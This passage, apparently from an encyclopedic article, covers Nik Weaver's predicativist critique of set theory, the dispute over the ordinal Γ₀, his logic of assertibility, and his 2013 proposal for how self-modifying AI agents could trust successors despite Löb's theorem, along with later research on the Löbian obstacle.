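Some theorems are lost, most famously the Cantor–Bendixson theorem that every closed set of real numbers is the union of a countable set and a closed set with no isolated points. Weaver considers such results dispensable. He also acknowledged in 2005 that the only way to settle how much of mathematics survives was to translate large parts of it into J₂, which nobody had done.

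Weaver uses ordinary logic inside J₂ because one can in principle survey the whole domain. He requires intuitionistic logic, which does not assume the law of excluded middle ("A or not A"), for reasoning about all sets that anyone might ever construct. This domain can always grow, so a statement about everything in it need not already be true or false.

### How defenders of set theory reply

Defenders of ZFC have tried to find scientific uses for the disputed mathematics. Geoffrey Hellman suggested that quantum field theory needs nonseparable spaces. Weaver answers that the ones it uses, such as B(H), are separable in a weaker topology, and that predicative systems can handle them.

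Penelope Maddy's defence is harder to answer, because she rejects the demand for an outside justification. She holds that mathematicians should judge axioms by how well they serve mathematical goals, and ZFC has served them well as a common framework. Weaver's own career gives her view some support. He needed axioms beyond ZFC to make progress on questions about algebras raised by the analysts Naimark and, later, Brown, Douglas and Fillmore.

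Weaver's reply to Maddy is again that mathematicians may like an axiom for reasons unrelated to whether its arithmetical consequences are true. He does not want set theorists to stop work, but he reinterprets their theorems as facts about formal systems. Independence results keep their full meaning under this reading, since Peano arithmetic can prove that if ZFC is consistent, it remains so when one adds the continuum hypothesis or its negation. A theorem such as Tanaka's loses some of its meaning, because it is no longer a discovery about an algebra, only about what follows from ZFC.

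### The dispute over Γ₀

Since the 1960s, most logicians have also believed that predicative mathematics is too weak to prove some well-known theorems. They measure its strength with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity: 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, ω + 1, and later ω², ω^ω and beyond. Each ordinal is the length of a well-ordering, an ordering in which every nonempty subset has a least member. One measure of a formal system's strength is how long an ordering it can prove to be a well-ordering. Peano arithmetic can do this for orderings of every length below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

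The ordinal Γ₀ is far larger. The Veblen functions begin with φ₀(β) = ω^β, and each later φ_α lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave fixed, so φ₁(0) = ε₀. Γ₀ is the limit of the sequence defined by γ₁ = 1 and γₙ₊₁ = φ_{γₙ}(0).

Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently argued that Γ₀ is the first ordinal that predicative reasoning cannot prove to be well-ordered. They relied on Georg Kreisel's idea that anyone who trusts a formal system should also trust a stronger one that treats the first system's theorems as true. Repeating this step gives a transfinite series of systems S_a, where a is a code for an ordinal. A predicativist may use S_a only after proving, in a system already accepted, that the ordering up to a is a well-ordering. A predicativist can reach every ordinal below Γ₀ in finitely many such steps, but not Γ₀ itself. This limit would rule out a predicative proof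 of Kruskal's theorem, which says that in any infinite sequence of finite trees some tree embeds in a later one, because the theorem implies that Γ₀ is well-ordered.

Weaver makes two objections in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*. The first is that what the predicativist has proved about a does not justify trusting S_a. A set of codes is progressive if it contains each code whose predecessors it contains. The proof shows that every progressive *set* contains all codes up to a, but trusting S_a requires the same conclusion for the *property* "S_b is sound". Classically, one would form the set of all b with this property, but these systems make statements about all sets of numbers, so defining that set is circular in exactly the way predicativists forbid. In Weaver's view, the argument for Γ₀ relies on an impredicative step at every stage.

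The second objection applies even if the step from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is valid. The argument for this step is essentially the same for every n, so a predicativist who accepts induction on the natural numbers should conclude that every γₙ is well-ordered, and therefore that Γ₀ is too. To stop at exactly Γ₀, a predicativist would have to be able to take each step but unable to see that all the steps are valid.

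In *Solomon Feferman's response to "Predicativity beyond Gamma_0"* (2005), Weaver announced that Feferman had written a detailed critique, and posted it with his own reply. According to *Predicative well-ordering* (2018), Feferman thought his later systems had repaired the original analysis. Weaver notes that Feferman himself wrote in 1979 that a proof of well-ordering seems to give only an impredicative justification for repeating accepted principles. Weaver replies that the later systems bring in the disputed inference by other means, such as by letting a formula stand in for a set that a predicativist cannot form.

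Other logicians joined the argument on a mailing list. Weaver (2006), in *Feferman-Schutte*, quotes William Tait's point that each deduction in a system can be valid under some conception even if the general statement that all of them are valid is not. Aatu Koskensilta argued, in a message that Weaver also answered, that Feferman and Schütte were describing the predicativist from outside, so their account of what a predicativist would accept has to be true but need not be something the predicativist can prove. These are reasonable answers to the second objection, but they do not address the first, because they give no predicative way to get from induction for sets to the soundness of S_a. Friedman (2006), in *Weaver's error?*, argued instead that "predicativity" does not name one definite idea, and that the Feferman–Schütte system is a natural stopping point that fits the usual loose meaning.

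Weaver also claims to get beyond Γ₀ by predicative means, to at least φ_{Ω^ω}(0), the small Veblen ordinal, which is enough for Kruskal's theorem. The method uses truth predicates. One adds to a system S a predicate T that applies only to sentences of S, and takes as axioms that the axioms of S are true and that its rules preserve truth. The new system proves that S is consistent. Weaver justifies adding T by treating it as an infinite conjunction, "T(A₁) if and only if A₁, and T(A₂) if and only if A₂, …", which someone who accepts countable constructions can accept.

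*Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) gives the clearest version. One construction adds a hierarchy of such predicates to a system, and Weaver applies it n times to Peano arithmetic. The top system proves induction up to ε₀, which is γ₂, for every predicate of the system below. With each step down, the ordinal moves up one place in the sequence, reaching γₙ₊₁ for arithmetic at the bottom. This avoids Weaver's first objection because the induction is for predicates and not just for sets. The finite levels together reach every ordinal below Γ₀, and one more level goes beyond Γ₀.

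Weaver has not withdrawn the claim. In 2018 he repeated that the method reaches at least the small Veblen ordinal, but he doubted that predicative reasoning extends as far as the larger Bachmann–Howard ordinal. He also suggested that its exact limit might not be well defined. According to the 2022 paper, Asger Ipsen found an error in the original proof of an important lemma, although Weaver maintains that the lemma is true. The simplified proof in that paper reaches only just beyond Γ₀, so the claim about φ_{Ω^ω}(0) still depends on the longer work of 2005.

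Few logicians seem to have changed their minds. Koskensilta's *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis* (2006) describes the general reaction as indifference. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) keeps the standard definition of a predicative ordinal and mentions Weaver's contrary claim in a footnote. That same year, Weaver reported that a prominent logician had told him everyone agreed with Feferman and Schütte, and Weaver thought the logician was basically right about that.

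### Assertibility

The disputed step in the argument for Γ₀ is the inference from what a system proves to what is true. Weaver examined a more general form of this inference in *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009) and in later work, including the book *Truth and Assertibility*.

Classical truth obeys Alfred Tarski's rule that "A" is true if and only if A. The rule gives a contradiction when applied to "this sentence is not true". Calling the sentence meaningless does not help, since a meaningless sentence is not true, which is what the sentence says. Formal provability does not lead to this contradiction, because a sentence can be true without being provable in a given system. Assertibility lies between truth and formal provability. A sentence A is assertible, written □A, if it has a perfect rational justification, in whatever system. People can come to accept new axioms, so no single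 formal system covers everything assertible.

Weaver's axioms follow the constructive reading of the logical words, on which proving "A or B" means proving one of them:

- □(A and B) if and only if □A and □B
- □(A or B) if and only if □A or □B
- □(for all x, A(x)) if and only if, for all x, □A(x)
- □(there is an x with A(x)) if and only if there is an x with □A(x)
- if □(A implies B), then □A implies □B
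- A implies □A

The last axiom is called capture. On the constructive reading, supposing A means supposing that one has a justification for A, which makes A assertible. Provability in a consistent formal system containing arithmetic does not obey capture, because the system cannot prove every true sentence.

The law of excluded middle cannot hold generally in the logic of assertibility, because if "A or not A" were always assertible, the axiom for "or" would make either A or its negation assertible for every sentence A. Weaver keeps the law for statements about natural numbers, which he regards as definite, but not for statements about assertibility, because nobody can survey all the justifications that people might find.

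Release, the converse of capture, is the law that □A implies A. In *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), Weaver argues that release is circular, though it seems harmless because a perfect justification ought not to lead to a falsehood. One would accept release out of confidence that all rationally compelling proofs are correct. But once it is accepted, proofs that use it also count as compelling, so release guarantees the correctness of proofs that depend on it. He finds a similar circularity in the power set of the natural numbers.

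The liar paradox shows the difference release makes. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible", so that L is equivalent to "not □L". As usual in intuitionistic logic, "not A" means that A implies a contradiction, here 0 = 1.

1. Suppose L. By capture, □L. But L says "not □L", which is a contradiction. So L is false: not L.
2. Since L is the same as "not □L", it follows that not not □L.
3. Capture applied to step 1 gives □(not L).

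The argument stops here because intuitionistic logic does not allow one to remove the double negation in step 2. In classical logic, step 2 would give □L, which together with step 3 would give □(0 = 1). Even then, the conclusion would be that 0 = 1 is assertible, not that 0 = 1.

If we add release, □L implies L. Step 1 proved not L, so □L cannot hold. But L is the sentence "not □L", so we have proved L, which contradicts step 1. Assuming release only for the sentence 0 = 1 is enough to produce a contradiction. If □L held, step 3 would make 0 = 1 assertible, and release would then give 0 = 1. So □L cannot hold, which contradicts step 2.

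As a result, one cannot say that no falsehood is assertible. Steps 2 and 3 even refute that statement, since together they give "not not □(0 = 1)". The most natural objection to Weaver's logic is that a justification that could support 0 = 1 hardly seems perfect. In *Truth and the liar paradox*, Weaver (2011) accepts that justifying 0 = 1 would be disastrous but denies that this entitles anyone to rule it out. If people did, the argument above would become a compelling proof of 0 = 1.

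The six axioms are consistent, because they would all hold if every sentence counted as assertible. Their consistency therefore does not show that they describe assertibility correctly. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) combines assertibility with a predicate for meaningfulness and a truth predicate that obeys Tarski's rule and can apply to sentences about truth. He proves that the resulting system is consistent.

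## The paper on self-trusting agents and the MIRI workshop

The inference from "this system proves A" to "A is true" also matters for machines that act on what they prove. In *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how a machine could justify building a successor, or rewriting its own code, when it cannot even establish that its present reasoning is sound. Weaver, who had been writing about truth and circularity since 2009, wrote a reply. In a February 2014 interview with MIRI, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, he recalled thinking as soon as he read their paper that assertibility should be relevant.

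MIRI, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, held a workshop on logic, probability and reflection in Berkeley on 14–20 December 2013. According to MIRI, Weaver attended the first day and gave a tutorial on his reply. MIRI's *Research Workshops* does not list him as a participant, perhaps because he came for only one day, nor does it list him at any other workshop between 2013 and 2018. In the version of the paper dated 20 December, Weaver thanks the participants for a stimulating discussion and credits one of them, Cameron Freer, with a formulation of one of the paper's problems.

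### Löb's theorem and the spaceship

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that reasons in a formal system S containing Peano arithmetic. The machine may take an action only after proving a particular sentence that licenses it. If S is sound, then "if S proves A, then A" is true for every sentence A. Ideally, the machine could use this fact.

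Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, prevents this. If S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S already proves A. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Then S together with "not A" is consistent, and this larger system proves that S does not prove A. That amounts to the larger system proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. A machine reasoning in a consistent S therefore cannot generally go from "A is provable" to A, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

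In the interview, Weaver illustrated the consequences with an agent that wants to build a spaceship but must first prove B, the statement that the ship won't blow up. The agent has an idea for a proof, but the details are tedious, so it writes a program to fill them in. The program reports success. The agent can prove the program works correctly, so it knows that a proof of B exists, but it still does not know B. It has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the problem of naturalistic trust, meaning trust in another reasoner that the agent finds in its environment.

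The problem of reflective trust is the same difficulty without the second program. The agent may have a short proof that it could prove B, and even an algorithm that would write out a proof of B, when that proof is too long for anyone to write. It then cannot act on its ability to prove B.

An easy solution to both difficulties is to let "B is provable" license whatever B licenses. The agent still never infers B, so this does not conflict with Löb's theorem. But this solution does not work in two other cases.

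One is disjunctive trust. Let B be the statement that the ship won't blow up, and let C be a sentence that the agent can neither prove nor refute. Suppose the agent proves that if C is true, B is true, and that if C is false, B is provable. The agent then knows that B is either true or provable. Either would allow it to build the ship, but it cannot tell which one holds, so it may not build it.

The other is reflectively coherent trust, which arises when the licence covers infinitely many cases. Suppose the agent must prove that the ship will survive its n-th flight for every n. It may be able to prove that each case is provable, yet be unable to prove the general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether S could be designed to avoid this. Weaver answered that no consistent system of this kind can, using an argument from a 1962 paper by Solomon Feferman, his later opponent over Γ₀.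 Consider the statement "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". For any g, if the statement is true, a finite check proves it. If it is false, S is inconsistent and proves everything. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that every case is provable. If it could then prove the general statement, it would prove its own consistency.

Weaver also considers two ways of loosening the rules further. The first is to ignore the words "it is provable that" in a licence, but this turns some truths into falsehoods. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1". The second is to add a truth predicate to S. This leads to the liar paradox if the predicate applies to sentences containing it, and otherwise the predicate cannot be used to justify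 trusting proofs that contain it.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's solution uses assertibility in place of truth. He adds the symbol □ to the language of S, along with induction for statements containing □ and his axioms for assertibility, which include capture (A implies □A). He calls the resulting list the main axioms. He then adds a "jump" axiom, which states that every main axiom is assertible, and calls the whole system S_□.

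According to Weaver's Theorem 3.1, S_□ proves that every theorem of S_□ is assertible. The proof uses induction to show that every line of a derivation is assertible, including the last. The main axioms are assertible by the jump axiom, and the jump axiom is assertible by capture. Each later line B follows from earlier lines A and "A implies B", and by Weaver's axiom for "implies", B is assertible if they are.

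S_□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can already prove, by Feferman's argument, that for each g it is provable that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. By Theorem 3.1 each of these statements is assertible, and by the axiom for "for all" the general statement is assertible too. Gödel's and Löb's theorems still hold, because S_□ cannot infer A from □A.

The agent therefore needs permission to act on □A. Weaver's "box rule" is that whenever A licenses an action, □A licenses it as well. This is enough for all four problems:

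- In naturalistic and reflective trust, the agent knows that B is provable. Theorem 3.1 gives □B, so it can build the ship.
- In reflectively coherent trust, it knows that each case is provable. Each case is then assertible, and so is the general statement.
- In disjunctive trust, it knows that B is true or B is provable. If B is true, capture gives □B, and if B is provable, Theorem 3.1 gives □B.

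The box rule does not bring back the false licence "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1". Theorem 3.1 goes from provability to assertibility, but not the reverse, and "if □A then □B" does not generally yield □(A implies B).

### Whether □A is a safe licence

It is odd to build a spaceship on the basis of □B when B does not follow from it. Weaver justifies this with Theorem 3.2, which states that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S_□ does not prove A, □A, □□A or A with any larger number of boxes. Any arithmetical sentence that the agent proves to be assertible is therefore true. To prove the theorem, Weaver sorts false sentences into levels. False sentences of arithmetic are at level 0, and □A becomes false one level after A does. He then checks that no axiom is false at any level and that the rule of inference never derives a sentence in these levels from sentences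 outside them.

Only the agent's designers have this guarantee. Because of the liar argument, S_□ cannot consistently prove even that 0 = 1 is not assertible. So the agent cannot prove that the box rule is safe, and follows it because its designers programmed it to. The theorem also covers only arithmetic, and statements about spaceships need a richer language, but Weaver expected the method to extend to other systems.

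The assumption that S is sound matters a great deal. Take S to be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, this system is consistent, so it does not prove 0 = 1. But it proves that 0 = 1 is provable, so S_□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is then assertible, and the box rule permits the agent to do anything, including launching a ship that will explode. The simpler rule of accepting "B is provable" fails in the same way. An agent that had to prove B itself, rather than that B is provable, would at least not be permitted every action at once.

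If ZFC proves false statements about arithmetic, as Weaver suspects, Theorem 3.2 does not protect an agent that reasons in ZFC. He suggested that one could prove a version of the theorem for ZFC by assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist, and someone who shares his doubts about ZFC has even less reason to believe in them.

### Chains of successors

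Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were mainly interested in delegation, where the first agent lets a second one act by itself. The first agent then has to approve every judgement the second might make, not just one proof. An agent that rewrites its own code is in the same position. One cautious solution is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, which turns the problem back into naturalistic trust. For self-modification, this could mean limiting which parts of its code the agent may rewrite.

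Weaver's boxes allow finite chains of agents in which each successor can act. Suppose the first agent will build the ship if it can prove □⁹B, which is B with nine boxes in front. It can build a successor that requires □⁸B. If the successor proves □⁸B, then □⁸B is provable, so by Theorem 3.1 □⁹B holds, which meets the first agent's standard. The successor can in turn build an agent that requires □⁷B, and so on. All these agents reason in the same system, but each has a stricter standard for acting than the one before. The tenth must prove B itself, which has no box left to remove.

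For an infinite chain, Weaver adds symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Ordinary natural numbers cannot satisfy all of these axioms, because they cannot decrease forever. However, any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and some ordinary numbers always satisfy those few, so the axioms do not produce a contradiction. The symbols stand for nonstandard numbers, which behave like infinitely large natural numbers.

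Let G be the statement that the agents' goal is achieved. The i-th agent may take an action only if it can prove that the action leads to G with κᵢ boxes in front. The first agent can reason that if it activates the second, the second will take some action, having first proved that this action leads to G with κ₂ boxes. By Theorem 3.1 that proof's conclusion is assertible, and by capture it is assertible that the second agent takes the action. So G with κ₂ boxes is assertible, which adds one box for a total of κ₁, and the first agent may therefore activate the second. Every agent in the chain can use the same argument, and because the κᵢ have no definite values, no agent's standard is really stricter than its predecessor's.

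Weaver admitted that this solution was nonstandard, and he thought the same of the two that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found. His construction assumes that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 hold for the enlarged system. It also gives up the box rule, since an agent that accepted extra boxes would no longer have a fixed number of them. He suggested that transfinite numbers of boxes could restore the rule but did not work this out.

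### Objections from the workshop

Benja Fallenstein, who worked with MIRI, responded in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* on the day the workshop opened. The response discusses only the simpler idea of accepting a proof of B, a proof that B is provable, a proof that it is provable that B is provable, and so on. Suppose an agent finds a theorem prover that displays a sentence whenever it has found any of these proofs for it. The agent then knows that the sentence follows "it is provable that" repeated some number n of times in a statement that has been proved, but if the display does not show n, the agent cannot act on it. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both thought that such an agent still did not trust a system that reasons exactly as it does. Weaver's full proposal seems to have the same gap, because the box rule covers B with any specific number of boxes, but not the statement that B holds with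 some unknown number of them.

Fallenstein went on to argue that the agent might be right to refuse. A mathematician might believe a theorem because her thesis advisor told her, who believed it because his own advisor had, and so on through an infinite past. Each of them has checked that the previous one reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. Something therefore has to decrease along the chain, so that the chain ends with someone who proved the theorem. In the usual solutions to the Löbian obstacle, the agents' mathematical strength decreases. Fallenstein liked Weaver's idea because the number n decreases instead, while the strength stays the same.

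Weaver's finite chains pass this test, but the infinite one does not. κ goes down by one with each successor but is still infinite after any finite number of steps, so no agent ever has to build the ship. Yudkowsky wrote up the general difficulty at the workshop as the procrastination paradox. As the LessWrong commenter jessicata explains it, if each AI in an infinite sequence trusts the next, their system will prove that one of them eventually presses a certain button, even if every one of them leaves it to its successor.

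Weaver took the problem seriously, telling MIRI that it was not clear he should be allowed to delegate his goals to a copy of himself, which might then do the same. He had suspected that only nonstandard solutions were possible, and reported that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had since proved a theorem that made this suspicion precise. He felt that "something essential is missing from our current problem description", and wanted people to look for ways to change it. Among the existing approaches, he preferred Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" to his own. In Fallenstein's approach, the agents' proofs contain an unspecified number as a parameter.

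When asked how research so far from real software might be useful, Weaver agreed that it was very theoretical and compared it to pure mathematics, where most work never finds a use, some becomes very important, and it is hard to tell in advance which will. He does not appear to have made any public statement about AI since then. He returned to assertibility in 2025, but as a problem in logic.

### The Löbian obstacle since 2013

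Nobody seems to have developed Weaver's system for agents any further. Later papers on the obstacle usually start from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed this as a major open problem.

Some researchers have kept looking for a better logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. Two of these, S4 and S5, assume that whatever an agent knows is true, an assumption much like the release law that Weaver rejected. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

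Others have replaced certainty with probability. In 2013, readers of Fallenstein's post objected that any real theorem prover sometimes makes mistakes. The reply was that real machines would have to reason with probabilities, but that nobody yet understood how to do this for logical statements. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes how to do so as one of the workshop's two main themes. Armstrong pointed out the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

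In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used this observation to prove some first results about agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, roughly meaning that they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. The researchers did not find this very satisfying, because a single decision leaves no later decision-maker to trust. In another version, the agent makes each choice separately, but the proof has to assume that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. The researchers called that assumption unjustifiable, since it comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

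The obstacle still limits what people try to prove about self-improving AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system cannot fully certify its successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes instead that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof. This is the line-by-line checking that Weaver's spaceship builder found wasteful. It avoids the obstacle because the program never has to rely on proofs it has not checked. A computer can also check a proof much faster than a person can, but the approach does not help when the proof is too long to write down.

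Löb's theorem also has a more constructive use, in the study of programs that can read each other's code. Suppose a program cooperates with another if and only if it finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that the other will cooperate. When two copies meet, each will cooperate if such a proof exists, so the statement that they cooperate would be true if it were provable. This is the situation in Löb's theorem, and Andrew Critch's version for proofs of limited length shows that for large enough k the proof exists and both programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves this version under weaker assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit value of k that is large enough for a specific system as an open problem.
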